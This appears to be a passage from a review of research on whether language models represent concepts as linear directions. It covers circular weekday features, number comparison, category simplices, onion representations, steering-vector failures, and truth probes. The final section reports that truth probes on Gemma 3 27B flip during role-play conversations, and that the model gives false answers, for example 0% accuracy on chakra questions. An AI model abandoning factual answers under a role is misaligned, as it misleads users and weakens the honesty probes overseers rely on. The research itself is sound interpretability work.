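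Swapping one coordinate doesn't always give the right day on this circle. With Tuesday as the base and Thursday as the source, swapping along (1, 0) gives (−0.90, 0.78), which is closest to Thursday, as intended. But Friday has the same first coordinate as Thursday, so using Friday as the source gives the same point and therefore the wrong day. Swapping both coordinates always gives the right day.

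Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder features with similar directions. They ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 Small by a combination of the two scores. The group for days of the week ranked 9th, the group for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the group for months 28th. All three formed circles. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

Models were given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to find out whether they use the circles. GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 correctly, about what guessing would achieve, so finding a circle in GPT-2 does not show that the model uses it. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral 7B answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 143.

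In these two models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the starting day or month. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that different day or month. Moving the activation on the circle usually worked better than replacing only its components along the five directions of greatest variance, but that replacement left the rest of the activation in place, which could have counteracted the change.

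They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answers suggested that the angle encodes the day. Activations for phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between those for Monday and Tuesday, so the model can also use positions between the days.

The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether such features are rare or the search missed them. Their definition is also purely statistical, so a feature can be irreducible even if no later layer uses it.

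### Linear in more than one dimension

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 statement of the hypothesis, responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that the original wording had conflated two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly. The second was the one that mattered, and it has two parts:

- Composition as addition: when several features are present, their vectors add up.
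- Intensity as scaling: a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

A circle can satisfy both. Each point on it then lies on a ray from the origin, so a faint and a strong "Tuesday" differ only in length. A single direction is still enough to detect only Tuesday. In the example, the dot product with (0.62, 0.78) is 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day. On this view, most evidence from probes and steering vectors still holds, because it usually concerns one value of a concept at a time.

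Engels and colleagues accept this use of "linear". Their weekday feature in GPT-2 is a circle whose radius changes along a direction that seems to represent intensity, so they suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone.

Under this reply, representations can still be called linear, but each concept no longer has one direction. A circle has points in infinitely many directions from its center, and no single one of them is the direction for weekdays.

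Another reply is that a network may not use the curve. Lee and colleagues list several language models that arrange numbers in a spiral, but deciding which of two numbers is larger requires only their order, which a line can represent.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The activations for numbers lay on a curve, but the model did the comparison mostly with one direction per number. At layer 14, an attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, giving

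h ≈ v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂) + other terms

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ can be nonlinear functions. Neurons in that layer then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine the results. Swapping along v₁ and v₂ separately had almost the same effect as swapping their whole plane, which in turn worked about as well as swapping the full activation.

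The model computes the position of the larger number. When researchers copied activations from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, not 60.

This is good evidence that a curved arrangement doesn't imply a curved computation, but it covers only one model and one task, with two-digit numbers that start with different digits. Hindupur and colleagues expect that addition and periodic concepts may rely on more of the curve.

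### Categories as corners

A category such as "mammal, bird or fish" has more than two values but no circular order. Park and colleagues' follow-up paper on categories represents each value as a vector with a definite length. In the coordinates of the causal inner product, the vector for "animal" must have a dot product of zero with every non-animal word and the same dot product with every animal word. If the dot products with animal words differed, adding the vector would make some animal words more likely relative to others.

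For example, suppose the words for mammals all have the vector (3, 0, 0), those for birds (0, 3, 0) and those for fish (0, 0, 3). The vector for "animal" is then (1, 1, 1), which has a dot product of 3 with each of them. Its dot product with the difference between mammals and birds is

(1, 1, 1) · (3, −3, 0) = 3 − 3 = 0

It is also perpendicular to (2, −1, −1), the step from "animal" to "mammal". Descending the hierarchy therefore means adding perpendicular steps. (The right angles are weak evidence of learning, because made-up categories produce them too, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* showed.)

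The three category vectors form a triangle. In general, k categories form a simplex, a shape with k corners that spans k − 1 dimensions (a tetrahedron for four categories). The theorem assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to the categories. If the three corners lay on one line, the odds of mammal against bird would determine the odds of bird against fish, and some combinations of probabilities would be impossible. A single direction therefore cannot represent the whole category.

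Plots for Gemma-2B show roughly these shapes, and the published version by Park and colleagues adds tests on LLaMA-3. The theory covers only the last layer. A simplex may also just be an example of neural collapse. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, earlier work found this pattern in networks trained to classify inputs, which tend to place their classes at the corners of a simplex in the last layer.

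A simplex is compatible with the view that concepts are directions. "Mammal", "bird" and "fish" each have a direction, and the simplex describes how these directions are arranged. Engels and colleagues use a simplex with one axis per value as an example of a mixture, so it is reducible. The weekdays could also have formed a simplex, with seven corners in six dimensions, but a circle uses only two dimensions and keeps neighbouring days close together.

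### Storing position by size

The circle and the simplex at least occupy a fixed subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case where the vectors for different positions in a sequence share the same directions and differ only in size. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single activation, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30.

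Take two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The network stores the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of that:

| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |

To repeat "B, A", the network first outputs B, the dominant token. It then subtracts (0, 1), leaving a small A, (0.1, 0). Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

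All four activations lie on one line, in the order the table lists them. The second token alternates between B and A along that line, so no linear readout can recover it. Swapping the coordinate along the line replaces both tokens at once.

Yet the second token satisfies the definition by constant differences. Changing it from B to A adds (0.1, −0.1), whatever the first token is. Changing the first token from B to A adds (1, −1), which points the same way. The activation is also an exact sum of fixed vectors. This case therefore satisfies the definitions by differences and by sums, but not the definitions by readout and by swapping.

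Csordás and colleagues compared three ways of changing a token in the stored sequence. Two of them searched for subspaces to swap, one for each position or one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third added the difference between two learned token vectors, scaled to suit the position. The table gives how often the network then produced the intended sequence:

| Numbers in the activation | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled difference |
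|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

This counterexample is more serious for Olah's version of the hypothesis than the circle is. The vectors combine by addition, but making one of them ten times longer moves the token to an earlier position instead of making it more intense. Olah wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to be linear in this sense.

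Only the smallest networks depended on this method. A hidden state of 64 numbers has little room for the roughly 300 directions needed to give each of 30 tokens its own direction in every position, and the largest networks used separate subspaces. Onion representations also suit only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They add that large language models have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, which could favor similar representations, but they didn't test any transformers.

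### Tangent and normal parts

If some features are straight and others curved, it would help to separate them without knowing in advance what they are. Mackey and colleagues propose a way to do this. They treat the activations that occur in practice as a surface. At each point h, the tangent space contains the directions in which one can move while staying on the surface, to a first approximation. The normal space contains everything perpendicular to it. Projecting h itself onto the two spaces gives

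h = h_tangent + h_normal

A feature with one direction c and a variable strength s contributes s c to the activation. Changing s moves the activation along c, so c is a tangent direction. The contribution also lies along c, so it is entirely in the tangent part.

For a circle around the origin, a point (cos θ, sin θ) can only move along (−sin θ, cos θ). The dot product of the two vectors is

−cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0

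so all of the circle's contribution is in the normal part. Suppose h = (0.62, 0.78, 3), with Tuesday in the first two coordinates and an ordinary feature of strength 3 in the third. The tangent part is (0, 0, 3) and the normal part is (0.62, 0.78, 0).

This split only works if the circle has a fixed radius. If "Tuesday" can vary in strength, moving outwards also stays on the surface, so the circle's contribution becomes tangent too. The cone-shaped weekday feature in GPT-2 would then count as linear, as it does under Olah's definition. The split therefore distinguishes features by whether they can vary in strength, not by whether they have one dimension.

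To test the split, Mackey and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53 (so that 50 + 5 gives 2) and, at the same time, to reproduce a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. The network stored the numbers for the addition on two circles, which took up four of its 16 dimensions, and stored the list in eight others.

Keeping only the tangent part of the activation left the network's performance on the list almost unchanged but reduced its performance on addition to chance. Keeping only the normal part preserved performance on addition but badly damaged performance on the list. For these results, the researchers estimated the tangent directions at the input and carried them forward with the network's derivatives, which worked better than estimating them from neighbouring activations.

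This test was favourable because the network had more than enough dimensions to keep the tasks apart and its circles were nearly perfect. Other curves can have their own tangent part, although this effect was small in synthetic tests on helices. The split also depends on the inner product and the location of the origin. Mackey and colleagues defend the usual choices by arguing that normalization in transformers measures Euclidean length from zero.

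They then applied the split to three language models and read each part with the J-lens. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part gave better readings than the full activation on five of six sets of tests and matched it on the sixth. Results for OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B were mixed. On arithmetic, the normal part gave better readings than the full activation in OLMo, while both parts gave worse readings than the full activation in LLaMA.

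The results mostly support the view that directions encode concepts, though arithmetic is the most likely exception. But the J-lens is a linear readout, so it may be better at finding content that the model stores linearly than other content.

### When steering vectors fail

A concept's direction can also work for some inputs and not for others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B. For each set, Braun steered the model with the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. For most sets, this made the behaviour more likely on average, but for some behaviours it had no effect or the opposite effect on many individual questions.

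Two measurements predicted which behaviours would respond reliably to steering. The first was the cosine between the individual differences and their average, which measures how closely the behaviour meets the definition by constant differences. The second was how well the average direction separated the two kinds of answer. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

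The evidence is a correlation, and low agreement needn't cause failure. In the earlier example with digits, the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0). Adding this average would turn every 2 into a 3 for a later layer that reads only the first coordinate, even though its cosine with each difference is just 0.32.

The choice of prompts is unlikely to be the main reason steering fails on some behaviours. Braun tried seven types of prompt, which produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This result also makes it harder to claim that each behaviour has one correct steering direction.

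### Directions that change during a conversation

Even a direction that works well at the start of a conversation may not keep its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They trained a probe to tell factual answers from false ones, using the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". To measure how well the probe separated them, they calculated

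margin = Σ [score of the factual answer − score of the false answer]

over all questions. A negative margin means that the probe mostly gets the answers the wrong way round.

The margin became negative after a user announced "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, which forced the probe to track the facts when the expected answers were reversed.

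The new probe still flipped in other conversations, including one where the model discussed whether it was conscious and another where it claimed spiritual powers. The margin became negative for questions related to the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

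When a script had the model argue both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the margin switched back and forth as the model changed sides. Science fiction stories on similar subjects had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and don't interpret the changes as changes in its beliefs.

The direction may be stable but have the wrong label. In Othello, a probe for "black" failed because the network stored "mine", and the color that counts as "mine" switches every turn. Similarly, a direction for "true according to the current character" would look like a direction for truth until the character changed. It would also fit the result for opposite day, when the speaker knows the facts but says the opposite. But nobody has yet shown that such a direction is stable across conversations.

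The probes also read activations after the model had received the answer, so they can't show whether these directions influence what it says. In separate experiments, the researchers steered the model before it answered, and the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.
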